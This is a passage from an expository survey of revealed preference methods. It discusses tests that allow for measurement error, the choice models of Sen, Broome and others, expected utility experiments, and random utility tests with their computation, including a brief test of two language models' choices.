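TSₙ = n · min over γ of h(γ)′ Ω(γ)⁻¹ h(γ),

where n is the number of households, h(γ) lists the average errors, and Ω(γ) measures how much they vary between households. The cut-off comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each centring condition. The weights may look arbitrary, but a theorem by Susanne Schennach (2014) shows that nothing is lost by using them. If any distribution of errors satisfies the hypothesis, weights of this form can bring the averages as close to zero as we like.

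### Single people and couples in Spain

Martin Browning published an exact test of exponential discounting in 1989. The test uses the Afriat inequalities but is stricter than GARP, because a single discount factor and the interest rates determine the value of money in every period.

Measurement errors of at most 3% can make most perfect exponential discounters fail the exact test. Aguiar and Kashaev simulated 2,000 such consumers buying 17 goods over four periods, then multiplied every quantity by a random number between 0.97 and 1.03. The test wrongly rejected the model for 79.4% of the consumers when they all had a discount factor of 1, and for 53% when their discount factors ranged from 0.8 to 1.

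The new test wrongly rejected the model in 1.2% of simulations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the exact test produces a result for each consumer, while the new test produces a single result for all 2,000.

Aguiar and Kashaev then applied both tests to a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997, which recorded each household's spending in 17 categories over four consecutive quarters.

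| | Single people | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 185 | 2,004 |
| Share that fail the exact test | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| New test statistic (cut-off 9.49) | 6.5 | 71.0 |
| Verdict of the new test on exponential discounting | Not rejected | Rejected |

Single people and couples have almost the same results on the exact test, which treats all violations alike, whatever their size. The new test accounts for the size of violations and rejects the model only for couples. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that couples fail because the partners have different preferences.

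But the groups also differ in size, and a larger sample makes it easier to reject a false model. For a given departure from the model, the statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of households. Scaling the couples' 71.0 down from 2,004 households to 185 gives about 6.6, almost the same as the single people's figure. This calculation is rough, because chance adds to the statistic in a sample of any size, but it means that single people could depart from exponential discounting as much as couples do without the test detecting it.

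Aguiar and Kashaev estimated the power of their test, but only for large samples. They simulated couples whose members discounted the future differently. With 2,000 couples, the test rejected exponential discounting in 32% of samples when the partners had equal bargaining power and in 72% when they did not. With 3,000 couples, the figures rose to 69% and 97%. The test would presumably have much less power with a sample of 185.

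The result for single people also depends on the centring condition. When Aguiar and Kashaev required the errors to average zero for each category of goods, not just for total spending, they strongly rejected exponential discounting. They argue that researchers should choose the condition that fits the evidence about errors. Studies have found that people systematically overstate some kinds of spending and understate others, so the stricter condition is probably false for surveys. But comparisons with official records in Denmark and Sweden suggest that households report their total spending accurately on average.

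This is a good reason to prefer the weaker condition, but the evidence comes from outside Spain. Aguiar and Kashaev found no similar check of spending in the Spanish survey and assume that Spanish households answer much as Danish ones do.

### Misread prices in the laboratory

The second dataset comes from an experiment that Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 participants spent 100 tokens on three assets, each paying out in a different state of the world. They chose by pointing to a spot on a picture of a three-dimensional budget plane. Only 20 participants (12.99%) satisfied GARP exactly.

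Aguiar and Kashaev tested two explanations separately. In the first, participants chose exactly what they wanted but misperceived the prices. In the second, they saw the prices correctly but made mistakes in carrying out their choices. Both explanations assume that the errors average zero across participants for each asset in each round, which gives 150 conditions for three assets and 50 rounds. The test rejects an explanation if its statistic exceeds 179.6. The statistic was 17.9 for misperceived prices and 299.1 for execution errors, so the test rejected utility maximisation with execution errors alone but not with misperceived prices.

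Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misperceived prices are most likely the main source of error in experiments of this kind. The results count against hand slips explaining everything, but they show only that misperceived prices could explain the choices. Price errors may just be a more flexible explanation. For example, someone who bought almost none of an asset could have imagined almost any price for it and still have spent 100 tokens. A statistic as low as 17.9 also suggests that price errors that averaged out were easy to find.

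The sample is small for this test too. The chi-squared cut-off is reliable only in large samples, and the test requires estimating how 150 averages vary together from only 154 people's data. Both results are therefore less certain than their distance from the cut-off suggests.

### How large the errors can be

A centring condition limits the average error but not the size of individual errors. If everyone in a population makes the same two purchases as the rice and lentil shopper, everyone violates GARP, but errors in execution that average zero can still explain all of these violations.

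| | Meant to buy at prices (1, 2) | Meant to buy at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| The other half | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |

Each of these bundles costs 10 at the prices in question. Both halves satisfy GARP, because the first half could not have afforded (4, 3) on the second visit and the other half could not have afforded (3, 4) on the first. The average intended bundle on each visit is the one everyone bought. On the first visit, every person must have missed their intended amount of rice by 2 kilos, half of them in one direction and half in the other.

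Under Varian's test, such large slips are implausible unless σ is large. Aguiar and Kashaev's test makes no distinction between these slips and others, but it can still reject utility maximisation. They give an example with the same prices in which people buy almost only the more expensive good each time. Nobody can have meant to buy a negative amount of the cheaper good, so the possible errors are too limited to balance. It is also harder for errors to balance over fifty rounds than over two visits, as the rejection of hand slips in the laboratory shows.

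Aguiar and Kashaev accept that their test may lack power when researchers know little about the errors. They argue that this weakness comes from the data and that no other method could do better. Researchers can address it by collecting more information about the errors, which lets the test impose tighter conditions. For the experiment, they checked their two centring conditions against data on how accurately people see and click on points on a screen. Researchers could also use those data to limit the size of the errors.

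Their test also can't show how often any particular person makes a mistake, because it pools everyone together. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, analyses each person separately. He assumes that each choice has some fixed probability of being a random error and is otherwise the person's true best choice. The method uses the pattern of violations between pairs of choices to flag likely errors and estimate how often they occur. In an experiment with 47 participants, the middle half had estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5%.

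Under Dembo's assumptions, anyone who makes errors at a steady rate becomes almost certain to fail an exact test as the number of choices grows. The Houtman-Maks index doesn't solve this problem, because it misses random errors that cause no violation and so underestimates the error rate. Dembo's method assumes that the true choices are consistent, so it measures how much error this assumption requires but can't test the assumption itself.

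### Whether a misread price is an excuse

Even if misperceived prices explain the laboratory results, the argument from waste applies to the participants as much as to anyone else. Someone who wants the best deal but misreads the prices may have perfectly consistent preferences and still get less than they could have for their money, whether or not we call the misperception "measurement error".

Aguiar and Kashaev reply that the experiment itself may cause the mistakes. Participants had to read prices from a picture of a tilted plane, which is unlike ordinary grocery shopping, and little money was at stake. If the picture confused them, their violations are weak evidence about how they choose elsewhere. A test of utility maximisation should therefore allow for unsystematic mistakes caused by the design.

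This reply is convincing if we want to know whether people have stable preferences. It is less convincing as a defence of their decisions, because prices in ordinary shops can also be confusing, for example when packets come in different sizes. In the Dutch experiment, where participants also read prices from a graph, people with higher consistency scores had more household wealth. If misperception caused the low scores, the link with wealth may mean that people who misread the graph also misread the prices of loans and pensions.

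## The view that violations show the wrong model of the chooser

Aguiar and Kashaev suggested that Spanish couples failed their test because the two partners have different preferences. If so, the economist was wrong to model each couple as a single chooser, and neither partner needs to have made a mistake or misread a price.

The same defence applies to individuals. A violation shows that the person's choices did not come from a single stable and complete ranking of the options as the observer described them. The person may have had a good reason that the description leaves out, or a sensible way of choosing that doesn't rank everything at once. On this view, the violation is evidence against the observer's model, but it doesn't settle whether the person chose well.

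### The largest slice of cake

Suppose a guest is too modest to take the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when offered small, medium and large. Like Erna with the last apple, the guest breaks the contraction condition. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites the modest cake eater as typical of the examples Amartya Sen used against consistency conditions, and notes that these examples usually involve some dependence on context.

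Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent by themselves "essentially confused". Unlike statements, choices conflict only given some view of what the person is trying to do. Taking the small slice was a mistake if the guest wants as much cake as possible, but both choices were right if the guest wants as much as possible without taking the largest slice. To tell which, we need to know something besides the choices, such as the guest's objectives, values or norms.

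A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if they offered you tea or cocaine, you would go home. The offer of cocaine changes your opinion of the host, even though you don't want any.

In *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?*, Sen (1996) accepted that economists have practical reasons to keep using consistency conditions, but argued that any defence of them must refer to something outside the choices. Tests on purchases already do this by assuming that more is better and, less obviously, by relying on the economist's list of goods.

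We can make the guest's choices consistent by describing the options more finely, so that "the medium slice, with a larger one left on the plate" and "the medium slice, when it is the largest" count as different options. The guest accepted one and refused the other, which is no more inconsistent than accepting tea and refusing coffee.

The same method works for the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2). Both times, the shopper bought more of whichever food cost 2 a kilo. If they judge quality by price, lentils at 2 a kilo and lentils at 1 a kilo are different goods, so the bundle bought on one visit was not available on the other, and the violation disappears.

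### How far redescription can go

Redescribing the options can explain away any violation. If a good's description includes its price, every price change creates new goods, and purchases at different prices can never conflict. More generally, if each option's description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus. Any set of choices then fits some ranking, which leaves us with the empty theory that Samuelson complained about.

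The philosopher John Broome illustrated this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. He can defend this cycle by saying that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, Maurice has an ordinary ranking of four options.

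Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice may be a good enough reason to distinguish Maurice's two ways of staying at home, but the mere fact that they come from different menus is not. Under this rule, transitivity rules out some preferences again, but somebody has to decide which preferences are rational before checking whether they are consistent. Broome concluded that rationality can't be just a matter of consistency.

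*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) disputes that conclusion. It argues that decision theory starts from a description that already contains everything relevant to the person, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. On this account, Maurice's own concerns determine how many options he has. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* is more critical of using redescription to protect requirements such as transitivity from counterexamples.

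A researcher who can't see what people care about can still keep the theory testable by deciding in advance how to describe the options. Suppose the modest guest is offered four slices, numbered 1 to 4 from smallest to largest. The guest takes slice 3 when all four are available, but slice 1 when slice 2 is missing. Modesty can't explain this, because both times the guest could have taken either slice 1 or slice 3 and still left a larger one. The theory therefore still rules out some choices when the description allows for modesty, which it wouldn't if the description included the whole menu.

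### Several rankings

Another approach is to keep the original options and allow the person more than one ranking. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) looks for a collection of rankings such that every choice is the best on its menu according to at least one of them. The modest guest's choices require two rankings. One puts small above medium and medium above large, which explains the choices from pairs of slices. The other puts medium first, which explains the choice from all three.

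With n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough. Suppose a diner chooses from n dishes and doesn't order tripe from the full menu. For each of the other n − 1 dishes, we can write a ranking with that dish first and tripe second. If the diner orders one of those dishes, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If the diner orders tripe, at least one other dish must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing dish first has tripe as the best dish available.

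A model with n − 1 rankings can therefore fit any pattern of choices. A model with fewer rankings can't fit every pattern, and Kalai and colleagues showed that as n grows, almost every possible pattern needs all n − 1. If two rankings are enough to explain someone's choices from twenty dishes, those choices are highly structured. But the model doesn't determine which ranking the person will use on a new menu, so it summarises past choices better than it predicts future ones.

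### Eliminating options in steps

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a model that does make such predictions. In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004), a person applies a fixed sequence of comparisons, eliminating options at each step. The two-step version is called a rational shortlist method.

For example, someone looking for a flat first rejects any that costs over 60 a month more than another on the list, then takes the nicest of those left. Three flats cost 800, 850 and 900 a month, and the more expensive ones are nicer. In pairs, the person picks 850 over 800, and 900 over 850, because each costs only 50 more. But they pick 800 over 900, because the difference is 100. From the full list, they reject the flat at 900 and take the one at 850. Their pairwise choices form a cycle, although they follow the same reasonable procedure every time.

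The model still rules out some choices. If a person picks one flat over each of the others in pairs, they must also pick it from the full list. The step that separates that flat from a rival always removes the rival, so no step can eliminate the flat itself. The modest guest breaks this rule by choosing the small slice over each of the others in pairs, but the medium slice when all three are offered. No series of eliminations, however long, can explain the guest's choices.

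### Options that people overlook

In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay modelled people who have a single ranking but don't notice every option. They assumed that if someone overlooks an option, removing it doesn't change which other options that person notices.

Suppose a diner orders soup from a menu of soup, salad and tripe. On another day the menu has no salad, and the diner orders tripe. No single ranking fits both choices if the diner considered every dish on each menu. But perhaps the salad drew their attention to the starters, and without it they looked only at the main courses.

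We can still infer that this diner prefers soup to salad. If they had overlooked the salad on the full menu, removing it would not have changed their order. It did change their order, so they noticed the salad and ordered soup anyway. We can't tell whether they prefer soup to tripe, because they may have overlooked the tripe on the first day or the soup on the second.

With only three dishes, the model fits any choices. We can always suppose that the diner noticed everything on the full menu and ordered their favourite, but noticed only one dish on each shorter menu. With a fourth dish, the model can fail. Suppose the same diner orders salad from a menu of soup, salad and pie, but orders pie when there is no soup. By the same reasoning, they noticed the soup and prefer salad to it, which contradicts the preference we inferred from the other two orders.

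The models differ in which of the earlier examples they can explain.

| Model | Modest guest | Flat hunter |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, every option noticed | No | No |
| Two rankings | Yes | Yes |
| Elimination in steps | No | Yes |
| One ranking, some options overlooked | Yes | Yes |

Two models can explain the same choices but imply that the person wants different things. A guest takes the medium slice when the large one is available and the small slice when the large one isn't. Under the attention model, the guest must have noticed the large slice and prefers the medium one. But if the guest is modest, they might prefer the large one and take it when nobody is looking.

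### Salience

People may also notice all the options but misperceive them. The misperceptions in Aguiar and Kashaev's test average out across people. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, considers misperceptions that go in a consistent direction. An inattentive person starts from some default and adjusts only part of the way towards what is on offer. Salience draws a person's attention to whatever stands out from the default.

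For each person, Seror's method finds the strength of the bias that makes the corrected choices as consistent as possible. Seror applied it to the Dutch experiment and to the supermarket purchases that Echenique, Lee and Shum had studied. Inattention or salience accounted for more than 99% of violations, and salience usually fitted better. Another bias, paying too much attention to the first digit of a price, did not seem to explain all the supermarket violations.

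A correction meant to remove violations might succeed by making violations impossible. To check this, Seror calculated how often random choices would violate GARP before and after the correction, and found little difference. This is reassuring, but a fair comparison would also give each random chooser the bias that makes their choices look most consistent. If random choices then satisfied GARP too, the 99% figure would be weak evidence about real people.

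The correction also affects conclusions about taste. Women and older people appear more averse to risk in the original Dutch data, but both differences are much smaller after Seror's correction. On this account, some people stayed close to the safe choice because departures from it looked larger to them than they were, not because they disliked risk.

### Two people with one budget

A household can violate GARP even if each member has perfectly consistent preferences. Suppose one partner eats only rice and the other eats only lentils, and they have 10 to spend on each visit. The lentil eater spends 8 of it on the first visit, and the rice eater spends 8 on the second. At the usual prices they buy (2, 4) and then (4, 2), the same bundles as the shopper who violated GARP.

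Neither partner has made a mistake, and on each visit neither could have had more without the other having less. Yet the couple wasted money, because each partner got 6 kilos of food over the two visits and would have got 7.5 if they had split the budget evenly both times. So the argument from waste still applies to the couple, but the fault is in how they share money, not in either partner's preferences.

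This explanation fits any purchases of two goods, but it can fail with three. Suppose a couple buy a kilo of rice on one visit, a kilo of lentils on another and a kilo of beans on a third. Each time, the food they buy costs 3 a kilo and the other two cost 1 each. Assume each partner cares only about their own share.

On the day they bought rice, at least one partner must have liked their share better than what they got on either of the other days. Otherwise, the couple could have given each partner their share from another day that they liked at least as much. Together these shares would have cost at most 2, leaving at least 1 to spend on more food. The same argument applies to the days they bought lentils and beans. So each of the three days must be some partner's favourite, which is impossible with only two partners.

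In 2014, Abi Adams and co-authors used a household model to study spending over time, also with Spanish data. They found that couples' choices could look inconsistent over time even if each partner had stable preferences, because the partners may discount the future at different rates and renegotiate. This supports Aguiar and Kashaev's explanation for why couples failed their test. However, a model with two sets of preferences and changing bargaining power would fit more data than a model of one person, even if the two-person model were wrong.

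### Incomplete or intransitive preferences

The models so far each include at least one ordinary ranking. We can instead let preferences be intransitive, so that they can form a cycle, or incomplete, so that the person can't compare some bundles.

Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, give up transitivity. In their model, a person uses a different utility function for each pair of situations they compare, but stays consistent within each pair. The model fits the shopper who bought rice, lentils and beans in a cycle, but not the one who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), because those two choices conflict directly. Unlike utility maximisation, it also allows some purchases to reveal a dislike of mixtures.

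Incomplete preferences can explain the direct conflict. Someone who can't compare (2, 4) with (4, 2) may buy either one, because neither is better. So buying one when the other is cheaper doesn't show that they prefer it.

An experiment with two goods can't separate these explanations, because every GARP violation then contains a pair of choices that conflict directly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues therefore used three in *Ever Since Allais* (2025). In each of 50 rounds, 168 students at two Californian universities divided a budget between three assets. Only one asset would pay out, and all three were equally likely. If someone's preferences were complete but intransitive, their choices could violate GARP while still satisfying WARP, which rules out direct conflicts.

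Of the 168 students, 27 satisfied both axioms and the other 141 violated both. Only 23 had a longer cycle that didn't contain a direct conflict. For all but four students, removing the direct conflicts required shrinking the budgets exactly as much as removing every violation.

These results count against theories such as regret theory, in which preferences are complete but can form cycles. The evidence for incomplete preferences is weaker, because a slip of the hand or a change of taste can also make two choices conflict directly.

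In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when the odds were partly unknown. They reanalysed the experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev had used to compare misread prices with slips. Again, everyone who violated GARP also violated WARP. Some participants' choices also contained longer cycles without a direct conflict, so Dembo and colleagues suggest that a model may need to drop both completeness and transitivity. Preferences that lack both are logically coherent, but nobody has yet turned them into a standard model of risky choice and tested it on data.

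### Utility without expected utility

A person's choices can satisfy GARP and still conflict with expected utility, the standard model of choice under risk. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2023) illustrates this with two choices on a graph, and the following numbers have the same pattern. Two assets pay out in different states of the world. An investor buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), then has more to spend and buys (8, 4) at prices (2, 1). The second bundle would have cost 16 on the first occasion, when the investor spent only 10, so the choices satisfy GARP.

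Suppose the investor maximises expected utility and dislikes risk. On the first occasion, they bought more of the second asset even though it cost twice as much as the first, so they must have thought it at least twice as likely to pay out. On the second occasion, they bought more of the first asset even though it cost twice as much as the second, so they must have thought the first at least twice as likely to pay out. No fixed beliefs about the odds can explain both choices.

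Echenique and colleagues applied their test to 3,724 people in the Dutch experiment and two similar American ones. Many had a CCEI at or close to 1 but were far from expected utility. Only five fitted it exactly. The median Dutch participant's choices would fit expected utility only if the odds they acted on differed from the true odds by a factor of about 3.7 in at least one round.

Many of the choices that conflicted with expected utility were mistakes rather than signs of unusual attitudes to risk. Given two assets that were equally likely to pay out, participants bought more of the expensive one, which economists call a violation of first-order stochastic dominance. On average, they did this in six to nine of their 25 rounds. Making this mistake more often did not necessarily mean having a lower CCEI.

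Dembo and colleagues separated these mistakes from other departures from expected utility. For each of their 168 students, they calculated the CCEI for three successively narrower classes of utility functions.

| Utility functions allowed | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any well-behaved function | 63.1% |
| Only those that respect dominance | 28.0% |
| Only expected utility | 16.1% |

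The largest drop comes from requiring people to respect dominance. Since Maurice Allais's work in 1953, most criticism of expected utility has concerned a different requirement, the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after the same chance of some third prize is mixed into both. Popular alternatives, such as rank-dependent utility, drop independence but keep dominance, so they can explain only the gap between the second and third rows. For 85.1% of students, that gap in their own scores was smaller than the gap between a perfect score and their score for dominance.

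The small gap is not just the result of a weak test. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. Only about 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three assets, compared with over 80% with two assets, the number used in the Dutch experiment.

Echenique and colleagues stress the distance between utility maximisation and expected utility, while Dembo and colleagues find that dropping independence would gain little. These findings are compatible because violations of dominance account for much of that distance. The studies also use different measures, and only Echenique and colleagues assume that people dislike risk.

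### What a better fit costs

A model that allows more kinds of behaviour always fits the data at least as well as a special case of it, so a better fit is evidence for the richer model only if the improvement is larger than the model's extra freedom alone would produce.

When the odds are known, the alternatives to expected utility mostly fail this test. Dembo and colleagues cite work by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, who used the same three-asset data to compare how much of the predictable variation in choices each model captured. Expected utility captured 85.1% on average, and the more flexible alternatives captured 85.2%.

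The alternatives to expected utility do better when the odds are unknown. Many people avoid bets whose odds they don't know (ambiguity aversion). In *Ever since Ellsberg*, one asset had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Some participants bought nearly equal amounts of those two, so the unknown odds hardly mattered. Expected utility with equal odds gave 28.6% of participants a score above 0.9. Dembo and colleagues also tried two richer models, one that adds a single number for a person's attitude to ambiguity and one that keeps equal odds and dominance but drops the expected utility formula. Using whichever of the two fitted each person better raised the share to 50.0%.

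Some of that increase is automatic, because each participant's score comes from whichever of two more flexible models fits better. But when Dembo and colleagues allowed for ambiguity aversion in general, real participants' scores rose more than those of simulated random choosers with similar starting scores. The extra flexibility therefore seems to capture something real about how people choose. Even under the broadest class of ambiguity models they considered, about 32% of participants scored 0.9 or below, so ambiguity aversion leaves many violations unexplained.

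## The view that varying choices show varying tastes

The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) may have preferred lentils one week and rice the next, in which case neither purchase was a waste.

With only two receipts, this explanation can't fail, because we can suppose a new utility function for every purchase. It becomes testable if we know how often people make each choice and assume that tastes vary in the same way whatever the options are. A random utility model therefore assumes one fixed probability distribution over utility functions. The frequency with which people choose x from a menu B is then

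p(x | B) = the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks x first in B.

Stoye (2018) notes in *Revealed Stochastic Preference* that the distribution can describe one person whose tastes fluctuate or a population of people whose tastes differ but need not change.

### Frequencies of choices from menus

Suppose that three quarters of diners choose soup over salad, three quarters choose salad over tripe, and three quarters choose tripe over soup. Anyone who ranks tripe above soup must also rank tripe above salad or salad above soup. Only a quarter of diners choose tripe over salad, and only a quarter choose salad over soup, so at most half can rank tripe above soup. Since three quarters choose tripe over soup, no mixture of rankings fits these frequencies.

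A smaller majority would be possible. Border (2007) shows in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* that if all three pairs have the same frequency α, random utility fits whenever α is between 1/3 and 2/3. So 60% of diners can prefer soup to salad, 60% salad to tripe and 60% tripe to soup, even though every diner has a consistent ranking.

Around 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found a more general condition, which requires the frequencies for every possible menu. For each menu D and option x in it, the researcher calculates a quantity now known as a Block-Marschak polynomial, which *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) writes in this form:

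K(D, x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| p(x | E), summed over every menu E that contains D.

The sum starts with the frequency of x in D itself, subtracts the frequencies from menus with one extra option, adds those from menus with two extra options, and so on. Under random utility, the result is the probability that someone ranks x above everything else in D but below everything outside D. A probability can't be negative, so every K(D, x) must be at least zero. Block and Marschak proved that this condition is necessary, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that it is also sufficient, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts. If none of the polynomials is negative, some distribution over rankings fits all the frequencies.

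Guests who avoid the largest slice of cake can fail this condition. Suppose 30% take the medium slice when offered small and medium, but 60% take it when also offered a large one. Then K({small, medium}, medium) = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Under random utility, adding an option to a menu can never make people more likely to choose an existing option.

Researchers rarely have data for every menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any collection of menus. Make a list of choices, each consisting of a menu and an option from it, with repetitions allowed. Then find the ranking that would make the most of these choices. The frequencies can't add up to more than that number:

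p(x₁ | B₁) + … + p(xₙ | Bₙ) ≤ the largest number of the n choices that any single ranking would make.

The left-hand side is the average number of listed choices that people make, which can't exceed the largest number that any single ranking allows. For example, a ranking can include at most two of these three preferences: soup over salad, salad over tripe, and tripe over soup. The three frequencies can therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all be three quarters, which would total 2.25.

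McFadden and Richter proved that the condition, called the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, is sufficient as well as necessary. Border shows that it implies the strong axiom when a person always makes the same choice from a given menu. Every frequency is then 0 or 1, so the frequencies of the n choices in a cycle add up to n, but no ranking is consistent with more than n − 1 of them.

Stoye gives a short geometric proof. Each ranking's choices can be written as a list of zeros and ones, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each option on each menu. The frequencies consistent with random utility are the mixtures of these points, and they form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Under the axiom, no flat surface separates the observed frequencies from this polytope, so they must lie inside it or on its boundary.

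### Where two budget lines cross

Suppose many shoppers each make two visits with 10 to spend on rice and lentils. On the first visit, rice costs 1 a kilo and lentils cost 2, and on the second the prices are swapped. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ kilos of each food. On each line, the bundles with more of the more expensive food than of the cheaper one lie inside the other visit's budget.

A shopper who buys more of the dearer food on both visits violates GARP, so no well-behaved utility function produces that pattern. If every shopper maximises such a function, each can buy more of the dearer food on at most one visit, so the share who do so on the first visit plus the share who do so on the second cannot exceed 1.

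If 60% of shoppers bought more of the dearer food on the first visit and 50% did on the second, at least 10% must have done so both times, and random utility fails. If the shares are 40% and 50%, random utility fits, because 40% of shoppers could have done so only on the first visit, 50% only on the second and 10% on neither. Kitamura and Stoye note in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016, journal version 2018) that with two budgets the only restriction is that these shares sum to no more than 100%, provided nobody buys exactly the bundle where the budget lines cross.

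The same shares could describe one shopper who draws a new utility function before every visit. If the draws are independent, this shopper buys more of the pricier food on both visits in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of such pairs of visits. So a person with random tastes can violate GARP often.

### Kitamura and Stoye's test

With more budgets, each budget line or plane is cut into patches by the others. All the bundles in a patch lie on the same side of every other budget, so they reveal the same preferences, and the researcher needs to know only what share of people chose from each patch. A computer then lists every way of choosing one patch from each budget without creating a revealed preference cycle. Each of these types becomes a column of zeros and ones in a matrix A. Random utility fits the shares π if and only if

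π = Aν for some list ν of weights, none of them negative.

Two crossing budgets give four patches and three types, but the largest matrices in Kitamura and Stoye's application had nearly 80 patches and more than 300,000 types.

Geometrically, the weighted sums of the columns form a cone. The test measures how far the estimated shares π̂ are from it:

J = N × the minimum over ν ≥ 0 of (π̂ − Aν)′ Ω (π̂ − Aν),

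where N is the number of observations and Ω sets how much each patch counts. J is zero if the estimates lie in the cone. In the example with shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest shares that random utility allows are 0.55 and 0.45, if all patches count equally.

Even if random utility is true, sampling error can push the estimates outside the cone. To estimate how far, Kitamura and Stoye shift the shares so that they satisfy the model, then repeatedly resample the data. They also shrink the cone slightly, so that any condition the data only just satisfy is treated as having no slack. Without this step, the test could underestimate the effect of sampling error.

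They applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child. They grouped spending into three to five broad goods and examined blocks of seven or eight consecutive years. The estimated shares satisfied random utility exactly in only 8 of 75 tests, but none of the departures was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.13).

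Kitamura and Stoye explain why small departures were so common. When prices change only slightly from one year to the next, the true shares on two opposing patches may add up to just under 1, and sampling error easily pushes the estimate above 1. In one case, the estimated sum was 1.006. Seven or eight crossing budgets give many chances for this to happen. The test also assumes that the distribution of tastes stayed the same within each block, although the population was slowly changing.

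*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) reports evidence against random utility in the same survey. Youmbi instead models a population whose members need only satisfy WARP, so their preferences can form longer cycles. This model is more permissive than random utility, so it can't fit worse. The case for it depends on the rejection of random utility, and Kitamura and Stoye's results don't support that rejection.

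### Extensions and faster computation

Researchers have since adapted the test to other questions. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) applies it to consumers who care about both what they buy and how much they spend. *It's complicated* (2026) uses it to test whether people keep the same preferences when they live in a couple. Kitamura and Stoye mention an earlier version of that study as a case where the test did reject. *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (Koida and Shirai, 2024) replaces the search for weights with inequalities on the shares, which help show where a population's choices stop being rationalisable.

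The main practical obstacle has been computing time, because 25 options have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible rankings. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, avoid listing the rankings by treating each one as a route through a network. A route starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time until it reaches the full set. A distribution over rankings is a flow along these routes, and the Block-Marschak polynomials give the flow on each link. For 25 options the network has about 420 million links, which a single graphics processor can handle.

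One test on data from a choice-overload study with 25 options took 25 minutes instead of 57 hours. A test on all 25 years of the British data took 49 seconds instead of 9.6 hours. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) explain in *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting* that, for budgets, each step of a route removes one budget, and the patch chosen from that budget must lie outside all the budgets that remain.

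Chang and colleagues also tested choices made by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Random utility fitted neither set of choices, though DeepSeek's were significantly closer to it. A fixed distribution of consistent rankings therefore can't account for how either system's choices vary.

### Different tastes, same frequencies

Even when a random utility model fits, we may not be able to infer the distribution of tastes from the choice frequencies. Suppose half of a town's diners rank soup first, then salad, pie and tripe, and the other half rank salad first, then soup, tripe and pie. In another town, half rank soup first, then salad, tripe and pie, and the other half rank salad first, then soup, pie and tripe. The two towns have no ranking in common, but they produce the same frequencies on every menu. So we can't tell from the frequencies whether the diners who prefer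 soup to salad are also the ones who prefer pie to tripe.

Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that choices between lotteries determine the distribution uniquely if everyone maximises expected utility, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Turansick (2022) found the conditions under which the frequencies themselves determine a unique distribution.

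### When a population passes and its members fail

A population can also satisfy random utility when many of its members violate GARP. In the example with shares of 0.4 and 0.5, either of these populations could have produced the data.

| Visits on which they bought more of the dearer food | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Both (violates GARP) | 0% | 40% |
| First only | 40% | 0% |
| Second only | 50% | 10% |
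| Neither | 10% | 50% |

The share of violators could be anything from 0 to 40%. It can't be higher, because only 40% of shoppers bought more of the dearer food on the first visit. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the share of violators is between 10% and 50%. So a population that fails the test can have fewer violators than one that passes.

Im and Rehbeck (2022) call this false acceptance. They showed that with two goods and two budgets, a population is certain to fail only if more than half its members violate the axioms. With menus, a population can pass even if every member is inconsistent. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, imagine diners who choose between chicken and steak, sometimes with frogs' legs also on the menu. Half choose chicken from the pair but steak when there are frogs' legs, and the other half do the reverse. Every diner is inconsistent, but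 on both menus half the diners choose chicken and half choose steak. The frequencies would be the same if half the diners always preferred chicken and the other half always preferred steak.

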